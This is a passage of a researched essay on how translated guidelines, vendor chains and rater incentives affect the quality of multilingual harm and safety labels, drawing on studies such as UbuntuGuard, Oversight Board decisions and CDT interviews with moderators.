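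Raters also learn from the guidelines' examples, which often come from the client's country. Studying posts about Mexican immigrants to the United States does little to help a Kenyan rater judge an insult aimed at the Kalenjin. Replacing the groups in the examples with local ones solves only part of the problem, because groups differ in size, power and history.

Translating a gold item can change its correct answer. In *Multilingual Argument Mining*, Toledo-Ronen, Orbach and colleagues (2020) machine-translated an English argument against algorithmic trading into Spanish and back. Its position stayed clear, but the wording became clumsy. A gold item that is a high-quality argument in English might therefore be a poor one in Spanish, and a Spanish rater who correctly marks it as poor would fail the test. If the vendor drops raters who fail, it keeps the raters whose answers best match the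 English key.

Finally, guidelines change during a project. If the client edits the English version first, raters who use a translation keep applying the old rule until someone updates the translation. With five raters who each label 300 posts a day, a delay of ten working days produces 15,000 labels under an outdated rule. Nobody can find them later unless the project records which version each rater was using.

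### One Arabic word under an English rule

The Arabic word *shaheed* has several meanings, but English speakers usually translate it as "martyr". Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, banned the word whenever it referred to people the company considers terrorists. The Oversight Board, which examines Meta's moderation decisions, reviewed this ban in *Meta Must Loosen Restriction on Online Speech in Arabic-speaking and Muslim Communities*.

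The meaning of *shaheed* seems to have changed first in translation, where its several senses were usually reduced to "martyr," which sounds like praise. Meta's policy then treated every use of the word for a listed person as praise. If an Arabic newspaper used it to report a listed person's death without expressing approval, a moderator who understood the sentence would want to leave the report up, but the rule would require its removal.

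Moderators would agree with each other often, as they would under any word-list rule. A gold item based on the newspaper report would penalise a moderator who looked at the context.

The Oversight Board found that the ban had a discriminatory and disproportionate effect on free expression, which outweighed the concern that people might use the word to promote terrorism. Meta, which had asked for the review, later accepted the Board's key recommendations to end the blanket ban. A moderator with an old Arabic summary of the rules would keep removing posts that the new policy allows, which is the update problem described above. A classifier trained on those removals could also learn to treat the word itself as a violation, although the Board was examining a moderation rule, not a training set.

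### English rules, translated rules and local rules

The simplest practice is to have every rater read the English guidelines. Raters in all languages then work from the same text, updates reach everyone at once, and the client's staff can answer questions about the exact wording. However, each rater has to translate the rules mentally and nobody checks the result, so five raters may settle on five different meanings of "derogatory".

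After a case about a post with pictures of derogatory Arabic words, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta translate its internal moderation rules into the Arabic dialects its moderators use, which could reduce wrongful removals. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures*, Meta describes the proposal as a translation into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, and marks it "no further action". The choice of variety matters because insults differ between dialects.

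Requiring raters to know English also excludes people who read only Hausa or Swahili. In Niger, where schools have long taught in French, it excludes many educated Hausa speakers. People with little schooling are less likely to qualify, although they may know insults that a university graduate in the capital has never heard. Raters for SEA-Guard, a safety classifier for Southeast Asia, had to pass an English test.

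This selection may have occurred in *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to false statements. Its German and Chinese speakers had to read the instructions in English, and both groups were more educated on average than the English speakers. But the English speakers had to live in the United States, while the others could live anywhere, so the language of the instructions may not explain the difference in education.

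The second practice, a written translation, makes the work available to more people and gives them all the same wording, including any mistakes. Park and colleagues had one native speaker translate the instructions and a second check the translation. To make agency easier to judge, they gave raters three preparatory questions. Krippendorff's alpha for agency was 0.23 in Russian and 0.24 in Spanish, compared with 0.20 in English, so the missing Russian word did not visibly reduce agreement. However, each language had its own sentences and raters, and the researchers had removed raters who often disagreed with the others. The figures show that people can apply a carefully translated concept about as consistently as the original, though they may not understand it in the same way.

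Under the third practice, local experts rewrite the rules. Liartis and colleagues did something similar for lists of derogatory terms, collecting English, French and Greek terms separately from Wiktionary, a collaborative online dictionary, instead of translating an English list. People reviewed the whole Greek list, while a language model did most of the filtering in English and French and experts checked a 10% sample. A shortage of local sources can still limit local rules. The Greek list has only 288 entries, compared with 3,904 in English, largely because the search began with 965 Greek terms and 11,310 English ones.

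Local rules also make languages harder to compare. If raters flag 12% of posts in one language and 8% in another under different rules, the difference may come from the rules rather than the posts. A compromise is to keep the general policy and adapt the parts that depend on local knowledge. The Oversight Board suggested this for Meta's slur lists, and it wants the company to consult regularly with the targeted minorities in each country about them.

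### How well rules survive machine translation

Machine translation is the cheapest way to produce guidelines in many languages. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a test for guard models, also measured how well machine translation handles safety rules. The test began with questions that African doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts wrote in English. For each question, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules for a chatbot, and two other models wrote dialogues that followed or broke the rules. Google Translate then translated the policies and dialogues into 11 African languages.

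A GPT-based metric scored the translations from 0 to 100. To set a passing score, the researchers had one native speaker each of Swahili, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba review 20 translated pairs of policy and dialogue. They compared these judgments with the metric's scores, chose a threshold of 70, and kept only pairs in which the policy and the dialogue both scored higher.

| Language | Average dialogue score | Average policy score | Test pairs kept |
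|---|---|---|---|
| Ewe | 96.93 | 95.33 | 345 of 345 |
| Akan | 97.92 | 94.70 | 313 of 313 |
| Swahili | 96.99 | 93.30 | 435 of 435 |
| Zulu | 96.35 | 82.85 | 318 of 344 |
| Xhosa | 95.26 | 69.68 | 263 of 391 |
| Hausa | 93.31 | 66.37 | 278 of 468 |
| Luganda | 94.49 | 62.08 | 74 of 166 |
| Yoruba | 92.37 | 54.32 | 144 of 317 |
| Nyanja | 93.02 | 48.61 | 39 of 144 |
| Igbo | 92.36 | 42.62 | 98 of 388 |
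| Tumbuka | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0 of 261 |

The average score for Hausa policies fell below the threshold, while the average for Hausa dialogues was far above it. The translator, the metric and the language were the same, so Hausa alone does not explain the low policy score. Policies seem harder to translate than dialogues, or at least more likely to lose points on this metric. Abdullahi and colleagues do not explain the gap. The reason may be that the policies consist of conditions and prohibitions, in which a single wrong word can reverse the meaning.

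Onuoha and colleagues argue that the contrast between Hausa and Swahili, which went through the same process, proves that such gaps can be measured and fixed. The scores support the claim that the gaps can be measured, but someone would need to repair the Hausa policies and show that they then work better to establish that the gaps can be fixed.

The scores deserve some caution. Ewe has the highest policy score in the table, but models judging Ewe dialogues against English policies were wrong 41% of the time, compared with 19% for Swahili. A metric based on a language model may miss errors in a language the model knows poorly, and no Ewe speaker checked the threshold. The Hausa and Swahili scores are better supported because the threshold was checked for those languages, but that check relied on only one person and 20 pairs per language.

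Abdullahi and colleagues also tested whether models judged the African-language dialogues better with English policies or with translated ones. The test resembles an experiment on the language of raters' instructions, with models in place of raters. Eight of the ten models that could apply a supplied policy did worse with the translation, even though the researchers had already discarded the worst translations. OpenAI's guard model gpt-oss-safeguard-120b had the largest drop, with its F1 score (a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms) falling from 81.48 to 51.96. DynaGuard, a smaller guard model, improved from 67.79 to 75.37.

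Other tests with models found smaller effects. Liartis and colleagues found no significant difference between instructions in English and in the language of the posts. *Pushback in a Haystack* had a model label phrases using either an entirely English prompt or English rules with examples in the target language. The target-language examples raised the model's agreement (kappa) with one Yoruba rater from 0.64 to 0.68 and with the other from 0.60 to 0.66, but made almost no difference in German. None of these results transfers directly to people, because most language models are trained on far more English than Hausa, and many Hausa-speaking raters have read far less English than that.

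### Labels that change with the language of the text

Low agreement in a new language can be mistaken for a translation problem. In a Spanish pilot, Toledo-Ronen and colleagues asked crowdworkers which side an argument supported (its stance) and whether it was of high quality. The arguments were written in Spanish rather than translated, and the researchers used the same assessment guidelines in every language. Cohen's kappa was 0.71 for stance but only 0.04 for quality.

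Rater behaviour explains much of the low figure. Under the guidelines, raters were supposed to call about half of the arguments high-quality, but many approved more than 80%. If two raters each approve 80%, they will agree on 68% of arguments by chance, so actual agreement on 69% gives a kappa of only 0.03. The researchers also had no gold items for quality at this stage, because they doubted that the English answers would still apply after translation. English-speaking raters in an earlier project had reached a kappa of only 0.12 on the same question, so low agreement is not unique to Spanish.

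The researchers then excluded the most lenient raters. In later rounds they added translated gold items for quality, and one researcher removed items that translation had spoiled. In the finished dataset, kappa for quality was 0.29 in Spanish and between 0.24 and 0.41 across all five languages. To find the spoiled items, the researchers needed enough raters to see that many of them failed the same item. With three raters, a client could not easily tell whether the gold item or the rater was at fault.

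Toledo-Ronen and colleagues also tested directly whether labels survive translation. Human translators and a machine each translated 210 English arguments into German and Italian, and new raters scored the translations. The table gives the correlation between their scores and the original English scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Label and language | Human translation | Machine translation |
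|---|---|---|
| Stance, German | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Stance, Italian | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Quality, German | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Quality, Italian | 0.47 | 0.32 |

Stance survives translation almost intact, but quality does not, even when a human translates the text. Deciding whether an insult is hateful or merely rude may be more like judging quality than stance, because it also depends on tone. However, part of the loss is probably ordinary disagreement among raters. The new raters' kappas for quality were only 0.26 in German and 0.12 in Italian, and scores that noisy cannot correlate strongly with the original ones. The study did not have new English raters score the English originals, which would have provided a baseline. The gap between human and machine translation in Italian is better evidence that translation itself changed some labels.

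In *Pushback in a Haystack*, two people per language marked phrases in which a chatbot praised, confirmed or contradicted a user's false statement. For German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, the lead annotator first labelled English machine translations. Native speakers then saw those labels and could change them on the original text.

Both German raters rejected "praise" as a label for *bildhafte* and *praxisnah*, which had been translated as "vivid" and "practical". The English words apparently sounded more complimentary than the German ones. Such joint rejections were uncommon and occurred mainly in German and Chinese. When both Hindi or both Yoruba raters overruled the English label, the lead annotator had made a mistake, such as missing a phrase.

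The true number of mismatches may be higher, because people tend to accept suggestions they see first. The shared suggestions may also have raised agreement, as the Hindi and Yoruba pairs reached kappas of 0.87 and 0.89, while the English pair, which had no such suggestions, reached 0.82. Either way, the rejected labels are evidence about translated texts, because every rater used the same English definitions.

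Park and colleagues found a similar shift in single verbs. They took the agency labels that Russian raters gave to verbs in sentences and compared them with two substitutes, the verb's average Russian label and the label for its English translation. The average label was wrong in 31% of cases and the English label in 51%. For Spanish, the figures were 35% and 48%. Bilingual speakers had already removed doubtful translations, so many accurate translations still suggested a different degree of control from the original verb. Different raters and sentences account for some of the gap, but translating an English guideline's examples word for word could give raters examples that no longer fit the rule.

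### A different definition or a different question

The definition of hate speech can matter as much as the language. Liartis and colleagues used the United Nations definition, under which hate speech attacks or demeans people because of their identity. Eighteen volunteers from organisations concerned with online safety and digital rights relabelled 600 English, 400 French and 600 Greek tweets from existing datasets. Three volunteers labelled each tweet.

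The old labels were broader than the new definition in Greek and French, and narrower in English. Many Greek tweets labelled as offensive were insults that had nothing to do with identity, and the French data had a similar problem. Many English tweets labelled as harmless were clearly derogatory about an identity. A developer who merged the three original datasets would therefore have trained a classifier on different ideas of harm in different languages, and could not have told this from the labels.

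New raters replaced the old ones when the definition changed, so the comparison does not isolate the definition's effect. Liartis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the old labels may have been errors.

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) report in *Just a Strange Pic* that guidelines influence which AI-generated images raters flag as harmful. Their study could not test this, because all 637 raters worked under the same guidelines. However, the 5,372 comments they collected show that some raters went beyond their instructions. Some judged the text prompt although they were asked to judge the image, and others treated a distorted face as a sign of harm although the instructions did not mention image quality.

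The study offers better evidence on the wording of questions. Raters scored each image from 0 to 4 for how harmful they found it and again for how harmful others would find it. Men's scores averaged 0.77 for themselves and 1.13 for others, while women's averaged 0.98 and 1.21. A translator who turned "How harmful do you find this?" into an impersonal "How harmful is this?" could therefore shift raters' answers towards how harmful they think others would find the image. Differences among the raters also led to different judgments when everyone had the same instructions. For one image whose prompt contained a racial slur, every Black rater chose "safe" and every other rater chose "unsafe".

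### Methods from survey research

Survey researchers have more developed methods for this problem, because an international survey is useless if its questions mean different things in different countries. The European Social Survey, which covers more than 30 countries, uses team translation. Two translators work independently, then discuss their differences with a reviewer. An adjudicator settles the final wording, and the team tests the questionnaire on local people and documents its decisions. In some tests, interviewers ask people to explain in their own words what they think a question means. Park and colleagues used a shorter version of this process, with one translator and one checker.

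In back-translation, an older method, a second person translates the text back into the original language to see whether it matches. *Shaheed* would pass this test, because "martyr" becomes *shaheed* and then "martyr" again. Toledo-Ronen and colleagues also judged their machine translations to be good based on the overlap between the original arguments and their back-translations, yet the arguments' quality labels matched poorly.

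After collecting answers, survey researchers test for measurement invariance, meaning that a question measures the same thing in the same way in each group. A common model is:

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is a person's answer, η is the attitude the question is meant to measure, and ε is random error. The slope λ is how strongly the answer depends on the attitude, and the intercept τ is the answer expected when η is zero. If λ is the same in every language, researchers can compare how attitudes relate to one another. To compare averages between countries, they also need τ to be the same.

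A harm guideline can fail the second condition even when the labels within each language show no problem. Suppose posts range in severity from 1 to 10, and raters using the English guidelines flag everything at 6 or above. The translation uses a stronger word for "hateful", so raters using it flag only posts at 7 or above. Raters within each language agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, but the two groups label every post of severity 6 differently. If 8% of posts are at that level, the translated guidelines flag 8 percentage points fewer posts, and the second language appears to contain less hate.

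Finding such a shift requires people to label the same posts under both versions. Researchers could randomly assign bilingual raters to English or Hausa guidelines, so that the two groups differ only by chance. None of the studies described here did this with human raters, and no randomised test of instruction language on harm labels appears to have been published. Their designs changed other things instead, or several things at once:

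| Study | Did the instructions differ? | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Abdullahi and colleagues | Yes, English or translated policies | Nothing, but the readers were models |
| Park and colleagues | Yes, original or translated instructions | Raters and sentences |
| Toledo-Ronen and colleagues, Spanish pilot | No | Raters and arguments, compared with English |
| *Pushback in a Haystack*, labelled phrases | No | The language of the text |
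| Liartis and colleagues | Yes, a new definition | Raters |
| Wang and colleagues | No, but each image had two harm questions | Raters' backgrounds |

A randomised test with raters who read both Hausa and English could show whether Hausa guidelines change the labels they give, but not how Hausa speakers excluded by an English requirement would have labelled the same posts.

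## What interviews and leaked documents show about vendor chains

Raters seldom meet the people who write their guidelines. A vendor's recruiters, trainers and checkers stand between them, and at each handover someone can leave out a detail that the next person needs. Outsiders rarely see this process, because clients and vendors keep their agreements secret and discourage workers from talking. Most of the public evidence comes from interviews and from internal Facebook documents that former product manager Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021.

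Nearly all of the interviews and leaked documents are about content moderators, who decide whether a post may stay on a platform. Some vendors also supply raters, whose labels are used to train classifiers that judge other posts. Because the jobs differ, moderators' mistakes are only indirect evidence about safety labels, unless a company reuses moderation decisions as training data.

### The chain from client to label

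*Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), a study for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit in Washington, compared moderation in four languages. The languages were Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia), Swahili, Tamil and Quechua (a group of Indigenous languages in the Andes). The researchers interviewed 69 people, including moderators, platforms' policy staff, digital rights experts, academics and content creators. They also surveyed 562 social media users and held roundtables with 39 language-technology experts.

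By these accounts, the chain starts with a policy team at the client, whose members often have no expertise in the languages they oversee. One policy lead at a US company said the team considered adapting enforcement to a language only in a crisis or under government pressure. The vendor then recruits moderators, typically with an English test and an interview that barely touches on what applicants know about the region. Training usually lasts two weeks and relies on Western examples, such as posts from American celebrities' pages. It ends with a test on the policies and another on dialects, both of which moderators described as easy.

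Moderators then work through a queue of posts, and a quality analyst checks some of their decisions. The table lists what can be lost at each handover. The last column is an inference about who would know enough to spot the mistake.

| Handover | What can go missing | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Policy team to vendor | Harms that the original rules do not name, such as abuse based on caste | A policy employee who knows the region |
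| Vendor to new moderators | The difference between speaking a language and knowing all its dialects | A recruiter who asks where applicants grew up |
| Queue to moderator | The post's country, dialect or original language | A moderator who recognises the dialect |
| Moderator to quality analyst | The moderator's doubts about a decision | An analyst from the same country as the post |
| Vendor to client | The guesses behind a good quality score | An independent speaker who rereads the posts |
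| Platform to user | The reason for a removal | The post's author, who may not appeal |

Moderators have trouble getting corrections back up the chain. They told Elswah and colleagues that they had little power to change a policy, even when they were the company's best experts on the language.

The same few vendors serve several clients. The CDT researchers identified four main ones: Teleperformance, Concentrix, Sama and Majorel, which Teleperformance later bought. Majorel worked for both Meta and TikTok, so its hiring habits could affect decisions on both companies' platforms. The researchers could not identify any vendor for Tamil because neither moderators nor platform staff would name one.

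### Who spoke to the researchers

For *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (2024), Elswah interviewed six current or former moderators, six current or former platform employees and two digital rights advocates. *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (2024), which covers Swahili, draws on interviews with 14 current or former moderators, four advocates and lawyers, four content creators and one platform employee. That leaves 32 of the 69 interviews for Tamil and Quechua together.

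Neither list includes a vendor's manager, so the vendors' account comes mainly from their public statements. Some moderators may also have had reasons to stress what went wrong, since many had left the job traumatised and former Sama moderators in Nairobi were suing their old employer. Such interviews can establish that a practice existed and explain how it worked, but they cannot show how many wrong decisions it caused.

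### Kenyan moderators and Tanzanian posts

Two vendors in Nairobi handled most of the known Swahili moderation. According to Elswah's interviewees, Sama moderated posts for Meta from 2019 until January 2023, when it gave up the contract after international criticism of how it treated moderators. More than 180 people lost their jobs. Majorel briefly took over the Meta work and also began moderating for TikTok in 2023, a contract it still held in December 2024. Interviewees believed Meta had since moved the work to Ghana, but nobody had officially confirmed the move.

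The laid-off moderators sued Sama and Meta in 2023 and later added Majorel to the suit because it had recruited new people instead of hiring them. In September 2024 a Kenyan court ruled that they could sue Meta over the layoffs. The case is about jobs, so a verdict would not settle whether the moderation was accurate.

Both vendors hired Kenyans to judge posts from across East Africa. Elswah writes in some places that they hired only Kenyans and in others that they hired mostly Kenyans, with a handful who had family ties in Tanzania. Either way, the teams knew very little about Tanzania, which has more Swahili speakers than any other country.

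Kenya and Tanzania use some words differently. *Shoga* can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean "gay" in Kenya. TikTok's rules also differed between the countries. One moderator said that videos of khat, a leaf chewed as a stimulant, counted as drug content if they came from Tanzania but not if they came from Kenya, where khat is a cash crop. Moderators therefore needed to know which country a post came from and what its words meant there.

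When moderators did not understand a Tanzanian post, they guessed or asked a colleague or the quality analyst, who was also Kenyan. One former moderator recalled that the analyst would tell them to make a decision and raise the post at a later training session. If the decision was wrong, the moderator lost points.

This account suggests that somebody discovered some of the errors, but not who did or how. The same moderator said that the team gradually learned how Tanzanians and Congolese people use Swahili, so accuracy may have improved with experience. But much of that knowledge was probably lost when Sama's moderators left and Majorel hired new ones.

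JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns each post to moderators from the country where it was written. For example, a team member said that Rwandans review posts from Rwanda. Digital rights activists praised the results, but Elswah reports no accuracy figures for JamiiForums or for the Nairobi vendors, so the comparison is based on reputation.

### Agreement among people who share a mistake

Everyone on a Kenyan team can misread a Tanzanian post in the same way, just as northern Hausa raters can all miss a southern insult. If three raters and their analyst take a Tanzanian woman's *shoga* to mean "gay" rather than "friend", they will all agree on the wrong label.

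Hiring a Tanzanian rater would make the team look worse, because the new rater would lower its agreement score (kappa) and fail any gold item based on the other raters' interpretation. A vendor that judged its staff by these two measures might drop the only rater who interpreted the text correctly.

The overall error rate can hide the problem too. Suppose 300 of 1,000 Swahili posts come from Tanzania, and the whole team misreads 20 of those 300 in the same way. These mistakes affect 2% of all posts but 6.7% of the Tanzanian ones, and a Kenyan analyst who shares the misreading would find none of them. Even a Tanzanian checker would expect to find only one in 50 random posts, compared with about three in 50 Tanzanian posts. The vendor can only select Tanzanian posts if it has recorded each post's country.

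CDT's user survey does not show how common such errors were, because it covered all removals, whether or not they were mistaken, and could not count harmful posts that moderators left up. Only 22% of the Swahili respondents said that a platform had removed or restricted something they posted, the lowest share of the four language groups, compared with a high of 58% among Tamil respondents. The low Swahili figure is weak evidence that the Kenyan teams did fairly well, since about two thirds of the 143 Swahili respondents were Kenyans, whose posts those teams understood best.

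### Translated posts in Tamil and Quechua

Moderators reviewing Tamil or Quechua posts may not see the original text. Elswah and colleagues found that Tamil moderators had to review posts that software had translated into English, and that nobody told them the original language. A moderator who does not know that a text is a translation has little reason to suspect that an insult was mistranslated. Knowing Tamil would not help much either, because the moderator does not see the Tamil wording.

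Quechua moderators worked with rules that had been translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. They said some offensive Quechua terms had no Spanish equivalent, so no rule covered them and harmful posts stayed up. A representative of one social media company said the company sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. In such cases, both the rule and the post can lose meaning in translation before anyone compares them.

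These moderators spoke Quechua, which shows that hiring speakers does not solve the problem if the rules omit what they recognise as abuse. "Speaks Quechua" is also a loose description, because some varieties differ greatly from one another and people spell the same word in several ways.

The reported errors differ by language. Arabic speakers complained mainly about wrongful removals, while some Quechua speakers said they chose to post in Quechua because platforms hardly checked it. If these impressions are right, an Arabic classifier would learn from its training data to flag too much, and a Quechua one too little.

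### Arabic posts and reviewers in Morocco

Moderators of Arabic posts faced the Swahili problem on a larger scale. Elswah learned of six vendors in four Arab countries, whose moderators could receive posts from anywhere in the Arab world. Everyday words differ even between neighbouring countries. For example, *qar'a* means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. One moderator blamed most of the team's errors on language and said that managers had ignored dialects from the start.

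TikTok divided the Middle East and North Africa into three regions, each with its own slur list and cultural rules, and later merged two of them. Moderators found the rules poorly explained and hard to keep apart, so experienced moderators wrote an interpretation list for new colleagues. Such a list is in effect a second set of guidelines that the client may never have read.

The 2021 Facebook documents describe a similar arrangement and come from the company rather than its former workers. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism*, an Associated Press story, reports that most of the Arabic moderators were Moroccans, who struggled with the language's roughly 30 dialects and sometimes used Google Translate. One document called for hiring people from less-represented Arab countries and giving moderators only posts in dialects they knew. The journalist Jeff Horwitz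 told NPR, in a story carried by KQED, that Facebook had no system for sending posts to people who spoke the right dialect.

Facebook replied that it had spent two years recruiting more staff who knew local dialects and topics. It said of Arabic moderation, "We still have more work to do." Elswah's 2024 interviews suggest that the mismatch persisted, though they included only six moderators, who had worked for different clients.

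In 2022 the consultancy BSR reported that Meta had deleted Arabic posts about the violence of May 2021 at a far higher rate than Hebrew ones. The higher rate does not itself prove error, because the posts in the two languages may have differed. According to The Intercept (2022), Meta wrote that neither publishing its response to the report nor making the suggested reforms was an admission of wrongdoing.

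### What the 77% error figure refers to

News reports disagree about whether a 77% figure in the Facebook documents describes moderators or algorithms. MPR News says that moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close*, a 2021 WIRED article, attributes the figure to algorithms for detecting terrorist content and dates the document to December 2020. A Facebook spokesperson said that the figure was wrong and that the company had seen no evidence of such poor performance.

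The two versions also describe different quantities. In the first, people wrongly flag 77% of the harmless posts they see. In the second, 77% of the posts that software flags are harmless. WIRED's account is more specific about both the system and the document, so the number probably describes automated flags and should not be used as an error rate for human raters.

Even for software, the figure is hard to interpret without considering how rare terrorist content is. The WIRED article calls it worse than a coin flip, but if one Arabic post in 1,000 promoted terrorism, flagging posts at random would be wrong 99.9% of the time. Flags that are right 23% of the time could be useful for choosing which posts a person should read, but they would do great damage if every flag led to automatic removal. Elswah describes a Facebook tool in which human reviewers usually made the final decision, but the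 software could remove a post by itself when its confidence was high enough.

Human reviewers do not always catch the software's mistakes. The WIRED article describes a case in which reviewers agreed with an algorithm's mistaken flag. If the company had used the reviewers' decision as a label, the algorithm's error would have entered the training data as a human judgment.

According to MPR News, the documents also show that Facebook found it had been wrong in nearly half of the Arabic takedown cases that went to appeal. WIRED reports a share of nearly half for appeals by the owners of disabled advertiser accounts, which may be the same figure. People are more likely to appeal when they feel wronged, so the error rate among all removals could be much lower.

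The University of Edinburgh's *Deleted Facebook posts on Middle East conflict broke no rules* (2025) reports a rare independent check. Researchers led by Walid Magdy examined almost 450 deleted Arabic posts about the 2021 violence in Israel and Palestine and concluded that more than half should have stayed up. That is a serious error rate, but it covers only deleted posts about one conflict and does not separate moderators' mistakes from software errors.

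### Why clients and vendors work this way

Platform employees gave Elswah and colleagues several reasons for applying the same rules everywhere. They said one set of rules is easier to apply to billions of posts, treats users in different countries alike, and makes it harder for governments to demand special restrictions. Moderators also found a single policy easier to learn, and policy staff can correct it more quickly.

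TikTok's local rules show that the alternative has drawbacks. Moderators often forgot which rule applied where, and some could not recall the differences during their interviews. Local rules also make the label depend on information about the post's origin. TikTok removed videos of women in short sleeves if they came from a Gulf country but allowed them from Tunisia, so a moderator who knew both rules would still make the wrong decision if the country tag was wrong.

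It is less clear why vendors hired so few Tanzanians in Nairobi. Elswah and colleagues say that vendors wanted to avoid visa and immigration procedures. Yet a Kenyan digital rights advocate in the Swahili study said clients chose Kenya partly for its openness to workers from other African countries. Visas may have been a nuisance, but they do not seem to have been a serious barrier. A former moderator offered the simpler explanation that employers assumed all Swahili was the same.

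Scale is a stronger argument against having a separate moderation team for every country and dialect. JamiiForums has about three million users a day and relies mainly on human moderators. Facebook's outsourced moderators alone review about three million posts a day. Separate teams would cost more, and some would have little to do.

Companies originally kept moderation policies secret so that users could not learn how to get around them. Elswah accepts that reason but argues that secrecy now extends much further than the reason justifies. Moderators could not discuss the posts or policies with family and close friends, and one told others the job was "IT agent". The same secrecy prevents outsiders from measuring error rates, including those of any vendor that does the work well.

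### From moderation decisions to training labels

Elswah and colleagues state that moderation decisions serve as training data for automated moderation. If so, every shared error described above would become label noise. But they say this in a recommendation about working conditions and give no example of a company, language or dataset. None of these studies traces a particular decision into a training set or estimates what share of a classifier's labels began as moderation decisions.

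The overlap in workers and vendors between moderation and data labelling is better documented. As platforms automate more of their moderation, vendors increasingly assign their workers to label data for keyword filters, language models and image-matching tools. Sama's chief executive, for example, expressed regret over taking on Meta's moderation work and said the company would focus only on data labelling, for Meta and other clients. Sama had described moderation as 4% of its business. Elswah does not report who now labels Swahili data at Sama, or whether the company has hired any Tanzanians to do it.

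*Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) provides the most direct evidence linking moderators to training labels. The researchers interviewed 22 AI researchers and practitioners who worked on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic, Quechua or Indian languages more generally. Twelve were academics or students, four worked on safety at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok, and the others included start-up founders and vendor staff. One industry practitioner said their company had assigned Kenyan moderators to annotate Swahili dialects they did not understand. Attempts to send texts to people who understood them often failed because software was bad at identifying low-resource languages.

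This account from inside a client company supports the Kenyan moderators' story. But it comes from one person, and the two studies are not fully independent because Elswah worked on both.

The Arabic study describes a similar practice. According to Elswah, technology companies buy labelled training data from outside firms, which often let Arabic speakers from any country label any dialect. Researchers who work on Maghrebi dialects said this had made the training labels inconsistent and biased, but Elswah does not report an error rate for any dataset.

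Annotators who share a gender, like those who share a nationality, can make the same errors. A Tamil researcher told Shahid and colleagues that gig workers, who are usually men, would rate the comment "you are my sweetheart" as harmless. Women on the researcher's own team who had experienced harassment recognised such messages as part of it. A panel of men could therefore agree completely on a label and still miss the harassment.

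Reusing moderation decisions can also introduce errors even when the original decisions were correct. Under TikTok's khat rule, a moderator correctly tags a video from Tanzania as drug content and correctly leaves an identical one from Kenya untagged. If a developer pools both decisions without recording the country, a classifier receives contradictory labels for the same content. A moderator may also have judged a whole video, while the classifier sees only its caption. Moderation usually requires only one person's decision per item, so there may be no second decision to use in calculating agreement.

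None of these interviews deals with preference labels. Choosing between two chatbot answers may require less knowledge of local slurs than moderation does, but the labeler still has to judge whether an answer sounds natural and polite in the reader's dialect. A vendor that treats Swahili as one language could make the same hiring mistake for both kinds of work.

Projects without a vendor have similar problems. *Building Better* (Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad, 2024) surveyed 81 people who had worked on more than 70 low- and medium-resource languages. Among the respondents, 57% had worked only on academic projects, 12% only in industry and 31% in both. When listing the shortcomings of existing resources, 78% cited too little data, 58% unrepresentative data and 25% poor annotation. The researchers acknowledge that their respondents, recruited through social media, professional groups and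 email, may not be typical of the field. The 25% also counts people who cited poor annotation, not labels that were wrong.

The survey report describes academics who could not find native speakers online and settled for people from the same broad region, for instance treating North Africa as a single language area. Swahili researchers at a CDT roundtable said they had relied on students and friends for labels, and some had used ChatGPT. A developer who stopped using vendors would therefore still have to find raters who know the right dialect.

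## How pay and quality scores change what raters do

A rater who knows the dialect improves a dataset only by recording an honest judgment. Raters who are paid per post, or who lose a bonus for disagreeing with a checker, may earn more by recording something else. The evidence for this is mainly economic theory, a few crowdsourcing experiments and workers' accounts of how vendors pay and score them.

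### Pay per post, time targets and penalties

Tseng and colleagues advise clients to consider how they pay a vendor, because a price per transaction may encourage faster work, while a flat rate with quality metrics may encourage better labels. This is their opinion as experienced project managers, and they report no comparison of the two payment methods. A vendor paid a flat rate can still pay its raters per post.

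Paying per post can tempt raters to rush. Suppose a rater earns 5 cents a post. Careful reading takes a minute and leads to errors on 5% of posts, while skimming takes 20 seconds and leads to errors on 15%. The careful rater earns $3 an hour and the skimmer $9. If 5% of the posts are gold items, the skimmer fails about 1.35 of them an hour and the careful rater 0.15. Careful reading would earn more only if the vendor deducted more than $5, the pay for 100 posts, for each failed gold item.

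In WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*, a Kenyan labeller recalls that the company could reject work for slowness or a single badly annotated image, and then pay nothing for the hours spent on it. If a vendor applied that rule to batches of ten posts, a rater who is right 95% of the time would be paid for only about 60% of batches. The rater could also go unpaid despite labelling correctly if the answer key was wrong, as it can be with translated gold items.

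Penalties can also bias labels toward "harmful" or "safe". If a rater loses three points for missing a harmful post and one for wrongly flagging a safe one, a rater who wants to keep a high score should flag every post with more than a 25% chance of being harmful. If the vendor reverses the penalties, the threshold rises to 75%. The rater would then label posts between those two thresholds as safe instead of harmful, even though their opinion of each post hasn't changed.

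Workers' testimony about time targets is hard to turn into exact figures. In IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025), an investigator at the human rights organisation Equidem quotes a moderator in Colombia who described 700 to 1,000 cases a shift at 7 to 12 seconds each. That many cases in an eight-hour shift would allow 29 to 41 seconds each, so either the moderator spent much of the shift on other things or one of the figures is wrong. *Engineered precarities* (2026), a study for the German development agency GIZ, mentions a limit of 50 seconds per task, based on one expert interview. The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya* summarises a report of workers who classify 26,000 videos a day, or almost one a second over eight hours.

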